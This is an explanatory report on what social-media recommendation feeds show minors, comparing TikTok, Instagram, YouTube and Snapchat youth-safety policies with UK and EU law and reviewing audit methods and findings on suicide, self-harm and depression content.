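# Youth-safety policies and what recommendation algorithms show minors

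## What do platforms promise about minors' feeds, and what counts as breaking the promise?

TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and Facebook set a minimum age of 13 for opening an account, according to Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), though younger children may use YouTube through an account that a parent supervises. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 91% for social media use among 13- to 18-year-olds in England.

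Much of what these users see comes from a recommender system, software that chooses and orders posts they didn't ask for. The resulting stream of posts is a feed, such as TikTok's For You page, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. Every company that runs such a feed publishes a policy on minors, which here means everything it says publicly on the subject in its community rules, recommendation rules, safety pages and announcements. These policies cover suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and hate speech, among many other topics.

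Researchers and regulators have repeatedly reported posts in minors' feeds that seem to contradict these policies. Whether a given post contradicts them depends on how the feed works, exactly what the company wrote, and what else the law requires.

### How a feed chooses posts

Companies differ in the details, but the usual sequence has five steps.

1. The system gathers candidates. Out of a vast stock of posts it pulls a much smaller set that might suit this user, for example posts that people with similar habits have watched, or posts that resemble those the user lingered on yesterday.
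2. It filters them, dropping whatever the company's rules exclude for this user.
3. It predicts the user's reactions to each remaining post: how likely the user is to watch to the end, like it, comment, share it or swipe away.
4. It ranks the posts by a score that combines those predictions. At this point some systems also apply dispersion, a limit on how many similar posts appear close together.
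5. It learns from the response. A few extra seconds on one video become data for the next round of candidates and predictions.

Most promises about harmful content depend on the filter, which uses a label on the post showing whether it breaks a rule or is unsuitable for minors, and a label on the account showing the user's age. An error in either label can let a harmful post through. For example, the filter will miss a self-harm video that hasn't been labelled, and it will treat a 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old as an adult.

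TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes how TikTok decides whether a post breaks its rules. Software checks each post's images, audio and text before publication. It automatically removes posts it identifies as violations with high confidence, and sends doubtful cases to human moderators. It may also send a video to moderators after the video has gathered many views. TikTok reports that in 2024 over 96% of the content its automated technology removed was taken down before anyone had viewed it. That percentage covers only removed content, so it doesn't measure how much forbidden material the software missed.

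The filter also checks each post on its own, so it can exclude an unacceptable post but doesn't account for the posts shown before it. The feed can narrow only during prediction, ranking and learning. A rabbit hole, meaning a feed that has narrowed to one theme after the user showed interest in it, can therefore form from posts that each passed the filter correctly.

### The layers of a published policy

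A company has several ways to act on a post besides deleting it, and most policies combine four of them.

The simplest measure is a ban, under which the company removes the post for everyone. A milder measure keeps the post out of recommendations but leaves it on the creator's profile. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, emphasizes this distinction most. Its *Content Recommendation Eligibility* sets "additional, stricter standards" for anything Snap's algorithms recommend beyond a creator's friends or subscribers. An age restriction hides a post from under-18s but leaves it visible to adults. TikTok largely merges age restriction with exclusion from recommendations on the themes of this report. Its guidelines put both under one heading, so a post too sensitive for the feed is also off limits to minors.

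The last layer is the default settings of teen accounts, which are registered to minors and have restrictions switched on from the start. Instagram has the most developed version. Its owner, Meta, says in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) that every user under 18 is placed in a "13+" setting modelled loosely on film ratings, and that teenagers cannot leave this setting without a parent's permission. The setting stops them from following accounts that regularly share age-inappropriate material or opening links to such material in direct messages, and it blocks results for a range of search terms. Parents can choose a stricter version called Limited Content. Meta introduced the scheme in the UK, the US, Australia and Canada in October 2025 and extended it to other countries in April 2026.

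Many teen defaults have little to do with the feed, however. TikTok requires users to be 16 before they can send direct messages or have their own videos recommended. Ofcom credits Snapchat with stricter default privacy for teenagers, including on location sharing, and YouTube with a ban on livestreaming by under-16s. These measures limit who can contact a child and who can see what the child posts, but they don't change which posts the child is shown. Another YouTube change that Ofcom mentions is a partial exception, since it lets parents cut their children's time on Shorts to zero.

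### What the companies say on each theme

The table sets out the rules in the companies' own terms. TikTok's wording comes from the guidelines that took effect on 13 September 2025. TooLongDidntRead's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to companies' terms, records TikTok's notice that new guidelines would replace them on 24 September 2026. The other rules come from Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, which applies to Instagram; YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy*; and, for Snapchat, a 2024 version of Snap's *Not Eligible for Recommendation*.

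| Company and theme | What it bans for everyone | What it keeps out of feeds or may hide from under-18s | What it makes exceptions for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: suicide and self-harm | "Showing, promoting, or giving instructions for suicide or self-harm"; highly detailed descriptions; plans; hoaxes | Other descriptions of acts; documentaries and fiction with detailed descriptions or non-graphic imagery | "Hopeful messages or personal stories" of overcoming, without methods; prevention advice |
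| TikTok: eating disorders | "Showing, describing, promoting, or glorifying disordered eating"; body-comparison trends | Restrictive diets; promotion of "ideal" bodies in unhealthy contexts; "ongoing personal struggles with disordered eating" | Nutrition for sport; religious fasting; diets under medical guidance |
| TikTok: drugs | "Trade, marketing, or promotion of regulated, prohibited, or high-risk goods" | Certain content related to "Alcohol, Tobacco, and Drugs" | Some regulated items from approved business sellers |
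| TikTok: hate speech | Content that "promotes hate or attacks people based on protected attributes"; hateful ideologies; slurs | "Stereotypes, generalizations, insinuations, or statements that may demean" protected groups | Reclaimed slurs; debate on public policy; documentaries; satire of hatred |
| Meta, for Instagram: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Instructions for "extreme weight loss behaviour"; mockery of victims or survivors; real-time depictions | Recovery posts with upsetting imagery, which only adults may view | Recovery posts in general |
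| Meta, for Instagram teen accounts: drugs | Whatever Instagram bans for adults | Posts "showing marijuana paraphernalia"; tobacco and alcohol sales | A parent may switch the setting off |
| YouTube: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | "Content promoting or glorifying suicide, self-harm, or eating disorders"; instructions; graphic images of self-harm; related content aimed at minors | Case by case: detailed discussion, graphic descriptions, recovery videos with triggering details | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context; public interest |
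| Snap, for Snapchat: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | "Promotion of self-injury, suicide or eating disorders" | "Edge-case content", such as jokes about suicide or posts that idealise disordered eating | News and education, though not on every part of the app |

Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat ban hate speech and drug sales in separate policies. Eltaher and colleagues also list hate speech among the content that platforms typically prohibit outright. The promise to minors about hate speech is therefore mostly the same as the promise to adults. When Meta announced the 13+ setting, it named drug-related posts, strong language and risky stunts as content it would newly hide from teenagers or stop recommending, but it did not mention hate.

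The exceptions matter as much as the bans, because they determine how to count many ambiguous posts. For example, platforms have different rules for videos by people recovering from eating disorders. TikTok considers whether the struggle is over, and it keeps personal accounts of an ongoing one out of the feed and hides them from minors. Instagram's rule depends on the images, and Meta puts recovery posts with potentially upsetting ones, such as a healed scar, behind a warning screen and limits them to adults. YouTube may allow, age-restrict or remove these videos, depending on whether the details might be triggering to viewers at risk.

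News gets similar treatment. YouTube may make an exception for material in the public interest. Snap is more cautious. Its *Content Guidelines for Recommendation Eligibility* warns creators that newsworthy or educational value does not automatically qualify a post for recommendation, and that Snap may limit disturbing posts to certain audiences.

Such exceptions are reasonable because a blanket ban on the subject of self-harm would also remove prevention advice and people's stories of recovery, which the companies evidently want to keep. But with these exceptions, a moderator, or a researcher checking the moderator's work, cannot conclude that a rule was broken just because an account was shown a video about self-harm.

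### How firm the promises are

Read literally, the policies commit the companies to less than a parent might suppose. TikTok's guidelines say the company will remove, restrict or withhold a post "when we identify" that it falls under the relevant rule. On this reading, a self-harm video that nobody has identified breaks TikTok's rules for creators but not its promise about its own conduct. That is too generous to TikTok for this report's purposes, because the guidelines also state flatly that TikTok does not allow such content. A family deciding whether to permit the app will reasonably take that as a statement about what the app contains.

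Meta says its "goal" is for teenagers to see what they might see in a film suitable for their age. It acknowledges that they may occasionally come across suggestive content or strong language, but says it will keep such cases "as rare as possible". It is more definite about posts that go against its guidelines for teenagers. It says teenagers "shouldn't see" these posts in recommendations, though it adds that no system is perfect.

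Meta puts no number on "rare". If a teenager watches 200 short videos a day, a rate of one harmful video in a hundred means two a day, while one in a thousand means one or two a week. A company could call either rate rare. A single harmful post is enough to disprove a claim that such posts never appear. Testing a claim that they are rare requires measuring the exposure rate, here the share of posts shown that are harmful, and deciding what rate is tolerable, a judgement the companies have left to others.

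### What the law adds

In Britain and the European Union, platforms are now held to legal standards as well as their own wording. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 divides harmful material into two categories. Primary priority content is pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Priority content includes abuse, hatred, bullying, violence, dangerous challenges and content that encourages people to take physically harmful substances.

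Section 12 of the Act has imposed duties for these categories since 25 July 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). Services that children are likely to use must run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to keep primary priority content away from everyone under 18. For the other category, they must protect children in the age groups at risk. Ofcom says that in practice companies must not make primary priority content available to under-18s at all, and must not push content in the other category to children in their feeds.

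A service must also use highly effective age assurance to keep children from primary priority content, unless its terms ban that content for all users. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. A company that bans suicide promotion for everyone, rather than restricting it by age, therefore has no specific duty to check ages for that purpose, but it must still have systems that prevent children from encountering the material.

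The Act's duties apply to platforms' systems, so one harmful post in one child's feed does not prove a breach, although a steady flow of them would be evidence of one. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the platform up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It opened a formal investigation into TikTok under section 12 on 16 July 2026, stressing that it had reached no conclusion.

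Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, but the Act does not list the content that is harmful to children. The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including risks to minors and risks from their algorithms. Eltaher and colleagues trace these risk duties to Articles 34 and 35, and note that Article 14 requires platforms to publish their moderation policies. They also cite earlier research that criticizes European moderation law for concentrating on reporting and removing content and paying less attention to how algorithms raise or lower its visibility. The risk-assessment duty is the main answer to that criticism, and its value depends on what companies write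 in the assessments and whether regulators accept them. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the European Commission accused TikTok in July 2026 of falling short of the Act's standards for minors.

### Three ways to fail

Reports about minors' feeds often mix different kinds of findings. It helps to sort the findings by what went wrong, because each kind needs different proof and a different fix from the company.

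The simplest way for a platform to break its promise is to recommend content that its rules forbid. TikTok and YouTube forbid videos that glorify eating disorders for all viewers, and recommending an adults-only video to a minor also breaks their rules. Eltaher and colleagues looked for harmful videos using test accounts, which researchers create with a chosen age and behaviour to record what the system recommends. They judged 15% of the videos that YouTube recommended to accounts with a stated age of 13 to be harmful, although the accounts had only scrolled and never searched. That share is high, but it may include videos that YouTube permits, because the researchers applied one framework of harm to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Showing that a company broke its own rules requires checking each video against the rules in force at the time, including their exceptions.

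A different problem arises from borderline content, which the rules allow one post at a time but which may do harm when many such posts appear together. A single video about feeling hopeless may be candid and even helpful, but an evening of little else may be harmful. Amnesty International tested this on TikTok with 40 accounts posing as 13-year-olds. According to Eltaher and colleagues' summary, within five or six hours nearly half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. Some of those videos may have been forbidden outright, but the high share matters more, because a filter that judges each post separately would not limit the proportion of borderline videos in a feed.

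In its 2024 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, TikTok acknowledged that "certain types of concentrated content" may cause harm without violating its guidelines, as quoted in Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025). It is less clear whether showing minors many such posts breaks a promise. Doing so violates no ban, but it would break a promise to disperse such content where a company has made one, and it falls within the European duty to reduce systemic risks. Proving that a feed did this requires a record of the whole feed over hours or days, because a screenshot of one post cannot show accumulation.

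Finally, an advertised protection may not work. Meta had said publicly that it would not show teenagers inappropriate posts, including posts about self-harm, eating disorders or suicide. PBS's *Instagram says it will limit teens to PG-13 content by default* noted that this "does not always work" and cited a report by researchers who had created teen accounts. The Republic's *Instagram says it’s safeguarding teens by limiting them to PG-13 content* quotes the report's finding that Instagram recommended a "range of self-harm, self-injury, and body image content" to these accounts. Meta responded with the 13+ setting, which it says goes further.

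The same post can belong under more than one of these headings. A video that promotes self-harm and appears on a teen account is both forbidden content and evidence that the account's protections failed. A protection can also fail when the content it lets through is harmless. If a search that Meta says it blocks returns results on a teen account, or a link that should be blocked opens in a teenager's messages, the feature does not do what Meta told parents it would.

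## How can outsiders find out what minors are shown?

Only the company that runs a feed has a full record of what it showed minors. Outsiders can pose as children, ask children, use data from real users or try to get records from the company. The exposure rate from a test account is the share of posts in one feed that were harmful, while the rate from a survey is the share of children who remember seeing something harmful, which can be far higher. If 1% of posts were harmful and spread evenly across feeds, nearly every child who saw 200 posts a day would see a harmful one within a week.

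### One audit, step by step

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a test of TikTok in France that combined hand-operated accounts with automated copies. A researcher set up three accounts with a stated age of 13, two female and one male, and scrolled the For You feed for three to four hours. The researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else, which trained the feed. The team later analysed a screen recording of the results by hand.

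A person can notice when a cheerful clip has a despairing caption. But people work slowly and can't repeat a session exactly, and three accounts say little about how much feeds vary by chance. The team therefore used one account's history to create automated copies:

1. They downloaded the list of videos the account had received and estimated how long it had watched each one from the gap before the next. They treated a gap of over five minutes as a break between sessions.
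2. They opened a new account, again with an age of 13, used a VPN to place it in France, and logged in on a physical Android phone.
3. Software played a set number of videos from the list, each for as long as the original account had watched it. The full list had 387 videos, and the team used different portions of it to vary the share of sad or self-harm-related videos.
4. They waited 30 minutes for the recommender system to update.
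5. Software collected recommendations eight at a time until it had at least 201. It sent TikTok no information about watching or skipping, so the measurement didn't train the feed any further.
6. Before the next run they cleared the app's data, uninstalled it and changed the phone's advertising ID, which apps can use to recognize a returning device.

As a control, other automated accounts with the same stated age watched only harmless videos. The team needed this comparison to tell whether sad videos appeared because of the viewing history or because TikTok showed them to every new 13-year-old.

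The automated accounts also received more mental-health content, but the effect was weaker than on the hand-operated accounts, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France files DSA complaint accusing TikTok of steering teens into selfharm*. The fifth step may partly explain the difference, because a copy stops reacting once measurement begins, while a person keeps rewatching.

### Scripted accounts

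Scripts make it easy to run many accounts in exactly the same way. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, ran 20 accounts in Italy through TikTok's website, ten with a stated age of 13 and ten just over 18. For four days, each account watched 88 videos a day in four sessions of 22, close to the roughly 90 an average user sees daily. The script waited 10 to 20 seconds between videos and gave no other sign of interest. One account from each age group also searched for terms related to harmful content.

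This design measures what TikTok offers a user who shows no preferences. It can't measure what TikTok offers a child who lingers on certain posts, because the script treats every post alike.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses software to choose which posts to like. The program runs the TikTok app on a phone, transcribes each video's audio, and gives the transcript and caption to a classifier. The classifier gives the video two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it fits a chosen topic and one for how negative it is. In the full design, the program learns by trial and error which actions steer the feed towards a target pair of scores. The reward for each new video is 1 − d/√2, where d is the distance between the video's scores and the target. If the target is (1, 1), a video scoring (0.1, 0.1) gives a reward of 0.1 and a perfect match gives 1.

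Learning this way takes thousands of videos per setting, and TikTok's bot detection interfered. So the researchers tested a simpler rule, in which the program liked a video if the classifier was confident that it matched the target and otherwise skipped it. After at least 100 videos, the program stopped liking videos and scrolled through 50 more. When the target was sad mental-health content, the account ended up being shown three times as much of it as a control account that had only scrolled.

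That result shows that likes and skips alone can steer the feed, but each experiment used only one account. The same classifier steered the feed and counted the matches, so its mistakes affected both. It performed poorly on self-harm and eating disorders, two of the themes that matter most for minors.

### Accounts steered by language models

Researchers can make a test account behave less mechanically by using a language model to choose how a fictional user would react to each post. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 fictional adult personas based on US census and polling data, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

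Each persona controlled 80 accounts, which differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. The researchers could then estimate the effect of one such signal:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are two values of the signal, such as two birth dates, and π is the persona's fixed way of behaving. Audits that compare real teenagers with real adults can't isolate this effect, because the two groups also behave differently. On X, the average effects across personas were mostly close to zero, but effects on individual personas varied in direction and were statistically significant about twice as often as chance would predict. Averaging over all test accounts can therefore hide a change that affects only some kinds of user.

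Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used a similar design to study advertising to minors on TikTok. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21, matching them on gender, location and interest. After a day of training, the two accounts in each pair ran in parallel for an hour a day over ten days. A language model used each video's title and description to classify whether it matched the account's interest. The account played matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.

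The pairing removes many confounding factors, but there was only one pair per interest, so chance differences between two accounts could look like an effect of age. The accounts were also shown very different numbers of videos in their hour-long sessions, from a total of 651 for one minor's account to 2,341 for one adult's. Comparing harmful posts per hour could therefore give a different result from comparing harmful posts per hundred.

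Nobody knows how closely a language model imitates a teenager. Morosini and colleagues argue that the model only has to behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalization. That is a good defence of comparing accounts with the same persona, because a constant bias cancels out, but it doesn't justify assuming that a real child would see the same level of harm as one of these accounts.

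### Evidence from real users

European data-protection law lets people request a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and some pass their viewing history on to researchers. Donated data show real behaviour, but researchers can't use them to test how a different birth date would have changed a volunteer's feed. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and a child hiding distressing viewing from a parent is unlikely to donate it. Some videos become unavailable before researchers can examine them. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, found that 294 of the first 3,862 videos they sampled from their own test accounts were no longer available. If moderators removed some of them for breaking the rules, the remaining videos understate how much harmful content the accounts were shown.

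In passive monitoring, software records what appears on a consenting child's screen, capturing videos before they disappear. It also records posts that friends send, which researchers must separate from recommendations. The method is intrusive, and children may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Such recordings can also improve test accounts. *PersonaAct* (2026), for example, builds simulated short-video users from recordings that real people agreed to share.

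With surveys, researchers can reach more children and ask about their health and circumstances. The British suicide-prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation (2025) surveyed children about which types of content they had seen on six platforms, then assigned each type a level of risk. A survey like this can show whether children who are already struggling see more harmful content. But the answers depend on memory and on how each child understands the question, and the researcher never sees the posts.

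Company records could answer most of the remaining questions. Morosini and colleagues, citing tests by X and Meta, say the strongest evidence about a recommender system's effects comes from platforms' own randomized experiments, but such experiments are rare and happen at the company's discretion. X released the source code of its recommendation software, but outsiders can't check what it would recommend without the trained model and the data. Even complete records of views would undercount harm if researchers relied on the platform's own labels, because a harmful video that moderation missed would count as harmless.

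### How the account's behaviour changes the result

Suppose three accounts with a stated age of 13 each receive 300 videos, and at first 2% of the videos promote self-harm or dwell on hopelessness (these numbers are invented). One account scrolls past everything at the same speed, one pauses on the self-harm and hopelessness videos, and one likes them.

| Account | Harmful in videos 1–100 | Harmful in videos 101–200 | Harmful in videos 201–300 | Exposure rate, share of all 300 posts | Exposure rate, share of last 100 posts |
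|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolls passively | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Pauses on harmful videos | 2 | 8 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Likes harmful videos | 2 | 25 | 48 | 25% | 48% |

An auditor could truthfully report anything from 2% to 48% for the same recommender system, because the result depends as much on where counting starts as on the behaviour. The figure of 96% of recommended videos on TikTok in Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), for example, comes from accounts that had already engaged with suicide, self-harm and depression content.

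Each recommendation also depends on earlier ones, so the 300 videos are not independent observations. One sad video shown by chance early on can shape the rest of the session. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of videos, m is the number per account, and ρ measures how much more alike videos in the same feed are than videos from different feeds. With one account, 300 videos and a ρ of only 0.05, the effective sample size is about 19. The pausing account's 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the videos were independent, but about 14 with an effective sample size of 19. An auditor also can't estimate ρ from a single account, and so needs more accounts, not just more videos from the same one.

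Real audits differ on how much variation between accounts matters. Xue and colleagues estimated a median exposure rate of 2.3% of posts across their ten youth accounts during passive scrolling, but two of the accounts reached about 14% and 25%. Saffari and Pierri used three accounts for each combination of age and country. When they recalculated their margins of error to allow for differences between accounts in sessions that included searches, the margins hardly changed. However, their accounts didn't linger on or like particular posts, so their feeds were less likely to diverge, and three accounts are too few to reliably reveal an unusual one.

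### Who decides what is harmful

Someone also has to label the videos, and labellers disagree. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who call most videos harmless will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of videos on which the labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, pairs of native speakers agreed on 80.3% of 300 videos. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was 0.54, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

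Xue and colleagues report 87.3% agreement on 100 videos but a kappa of only 0.45, and attribute the gap to high chance agreement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their final labels, which marked 41 videos as harmful. The agreement and kappa figures can both be right only if the labellers called just 13% or so of the videos harmful, so one of the two figures may measure something else.

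Software is worse than people at labelling harmful videos. The best model that Saffari and Pierri tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42 against the agreed human labels. It caught 52 of 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones. Its safety filter also blocked it from labelling about 1% of the videos in the main sample. Where the researchers could identify the topic, the blocked videos were concentrated in nudity and sexual content. In the study by Xue and colleagues, human labellers judged only 59% of the videos that GPT-4o flagged from their descriptions to be harmful. Software lets auditors label thousands of videos cheaply, but an exposure rate based on those labels needs a correction for these errors, and the correction can be uncertain. When Saffari and Pierri applied one, the country with the highest rate for 40-year-olds changed from Italy to France.

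Even with good agreement, a broad definition would still be a problem. Saffari and Pierri used 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines, ranging from self-harm to gambling and misinformation. In one comparison, their two labelling methods together flagged 1,591 videos, of which 623 were sexually suggestive and 25 concerned suicide or self-harm. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about self-harm from the overall rate. It also combines content that TikTok bans for everyone with content it only withholds from minors. For 13-year-olds' accounts in France, each type made up about half of the 24.5% of passively scrolled posts that the software judged harmful.

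TikTok raised a similar objection to the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, saying it "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky", according to Newswav's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online*. The objection is fair when a headline figure combines recovery stories with posts that promote self-harm. It is weaker when researchers report each type separately or deliberately count borderline content to see how it accumulates.

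### Why findings expire

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations. The work took about nine person-months. One study's code was no longer available, and another's lacked essential parts. Some papers left out how long accounts had watched each video. The team rewrote the software and ran new accounts through TikTok's website in January and February 2025.

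Several results had changed since the earlier studies. Following a creator had influenced the feed most in the earlier research, but watching videos had the most influence in the new test. The earlier studies had also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, whereas in 2025 watching a video four times had a strong effect. The feeds of two accounts with identical behaviour had an average similarity of 35% in one of the original studies and about 10% in the new one. The share of videos that matched an account's interests was roughly consistent with the earlier findings, at about 36% compared with a range of 30% to 50%.

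TikTok may have changed its recommender system, but Mosnar and colleagues also found flaws in the older methods. In some of the older tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos. The new results may overstate the importance of watching, because the accounts' likes and follows may never have reached the recommender system. When the team requested its accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary people who used only the website. Phone-based tests such as Amnesty's avoid this problem, though they are harder to automate.

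Findings also go out of date because the audited platform keeps changing. Trends pass, and one of the original studies had relied on a sports event that was over by 2025. By then, about one in four items was an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, far more than before. TikTok changed its page code during the test. It also banned five accounts before the test ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to stop testing there.

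Mosnar and colleagues studied personalization in general and didn't measure harmful content, so their results don't refute any audit of minors' feeds. The results do mean that an exposure rate measured in 2023 may not hold in 2026. A lower rate in a later audit doesn't prove that a company fixed something unless the auditors used the same methods and can rule out a change in what people were posting. Mosnar and colleagues call for researchers to repeat audits regularly and publish their code and data.

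### The platforms' objection

Platforms regularly object that test accounts don't behave like real teenagers. TikTok said that Amnesty's method in France produced a "predetermined outcome", according to Particle News. The objection has some merit, because few teenagers spend hours rewatching every sad video and skipping all the others. Test accounts also lack friends, other devices and months of varied history. Saffari and Pierri accept that their scripted accounts lack the richness of real behaviour and describe their findings as "upper-bound claims" about what TikTok can serve.

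Unrealistic behaviour can also understate harm, because an account that scrolls without reacting may see less harmful content than a distressed child who lingers on it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, based its test accounts on a survey of 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the group, 55% to 70% liked videos and 38% to 51% followed accounts. Passive test accounts therefore also behave unlike most teenagers, which probably makes the platforms look safer.

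Steering a test account does not guarantee what it will be shown. When Le and colleagues liked sad videos regardless of topic, the feed became no sadder than the control account's. A platform can also choose how its system responds to interest in a subject. For example, it can apply dispersion to posts about hopelessness however long a child lingers on them. A test that repeatedly signals such interest checks whether an effective limit exists. The companies' promises also cover teenagers with an unhealthy interest in self-harm, who probably need the protection most.

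### What an audit can prove

One well-recorded account is enough to show that a recommender system can deliver certain content to a user with a given stated age and behaviour, but researchers need a control and several accounts of each kind to show that the age or behaviour caused the system to deliver that content.

Test accounts alone cannot show what the average teenager sees, because that also depends on how many teenagers behave in each way. In the invented example, if 90% of teenagers scroll passively, 8% pause on harmful videos and 2% like them, average exposure is 3.1% of posts. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 6.7%, even though the test accounts' results are the same. Estimating the shares requires company records or a representative sample of real users.

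If an auditor found no harmful videos among 300 independent recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. It could be even higher if the recommendations came from a single feed, because they wouldn't be independent.

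## What do feeds show minors about suicide, self-harm and depression?

Auditors have reported that from about 10% to 97% of recommended videos were potentially harmful posts about suicide, self-harm, depression or wider mental-health topics. The rate depends mainly on how much interest the account had shown in the subject and on whether the auditors counted sad posts with no forbidden content.

### Accounts with a long history

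The highest figures come from the Molly Rose Foundation, whose researchers used Instagram and TikTok accounts that presented the user as a 15-year-old British girl. From November 2024 to March 2025, they studied popular posts under hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression, which gave both platforms' recommender systems data on the accounts' interests. In May and June 2025, they watched 300 videos recommended on Instagram Reels and 342 recommended on TikTok's For You feed, and judged 97% of the Instagram videos and 96% of the TikTok videos harmful. Some summaries of the study give the wrong sample size. CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025), for example, gives 242 TikTok videos.

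The foundation also sorted the videos by type. The types overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the video contained | Instagram, 2023 (100 videos) | Instagram, 2025 (300 videos) | TikTok, 2025 (share of the harmful videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion or glorification of suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| References to suicide methods | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| References to suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm | 55% | 44% | 55% |
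| Intense depression, misery or despair | 99% | 97% | No separate figure |

The last row accounts for Instagram's 97%. The foundation says that some videos were harmful in themselves, but that it counted most of the Instagram videos because watching many of them might be harmful.

Instagram introduced teen accounts between the two studies, and the foundation credits them with reducing the most explicit material, though references to methods rose. The earlier sample had only 100 videos, so chance could explain either change. The studies show more clearly that in both years an account with this history was shown almost nothing else.

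The foundation doesn't claim that a typical child would get these results, even one interested in the subject, and says it didn't try to imitate how teenagers use the apps. Both apps also prompted the researchers to say whether particular posts interested them. When they said yes to posts about suicide or despair, a message said they would see more like them for 30 days. If the researchers did this before or during the count, the percentages partly reflect explicit requests. The feature itself is still troubling. According to the foundation, Ofcom had wanted children to be able to reject recommendations, and both companies also let them ask for more.

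### How quickly a new account gets there

Amnesty International has twice tested how a new TikTok account's feed develops. Its report *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used 40 automated accounts with a stated age of 13, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before they finished, leaving 31 for analysis. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days and watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a prepared list. Some accounts used a list of 150 mental-health terms. Others switched halfway through to a shorter list of terms associated with depression and self-harm. A third group responded to both mental-health and general topics, and a control group responded only to general topics such as comedy and travel.

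By the fifth or sixth hour, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that showed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the control group received. Researchers also reviewed 540 videos by hand and found that the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. The manual review matters because the main automated measure used the same terms that determined which videos the accounts rewatched. Amnesty acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

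The feed changed faster when a person ran the account and could recognize a sad video even if it had no relevant hashtags. In the Philippines, 58% of posts from the 12th minute onwards were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide and were potentially harmful. In the US, the 20th video appeared less than three minutes into the session, and 57% of videos from that one onwards were related to mental health. At least nine posts within the hour romanticized, normalized or encouraged suicide. The Kenyan account took 20 minutes to reach a similar point, but 72% of its videos over the next 40 minutes were about mental-health struggles.

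In July and August 2025, Amnesty International ran the French test described in the previous section, with a researcher rewatching sad videos on three accounts. The times below are total scrolling time over several days:

- Within five minutes, all three accounts had received videos about sadness or disillusionment, before the researcher had signalled any preference.
- After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in all three feeds concerned mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive.
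- Within 45 minutes, two of the accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.
- Within three hours, all three had.
- In the third or fourth hour, both female accounts received videos that stated or alluded to specific suicide methods.

Watching and skipping were enough to produce this experience on the three accounts, without likes, follows or searches, but three accounts are too few to estimate how many French teenagers would have it.

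The automated copies of one of these accounts, described in the previous section, produced lower figures. Sad videos made up almost 13% of a copy's recommendations when they were 4.9% of the history it had replayed, and 16% when they were 7.6%. Self-harm videos had a weaker effect, and sad and self-harm videos together made up at most 21.4% of recommendations. Amnesty suggests that the copies' figures were lower partly because some of the original videos were no longer available for them to watch.

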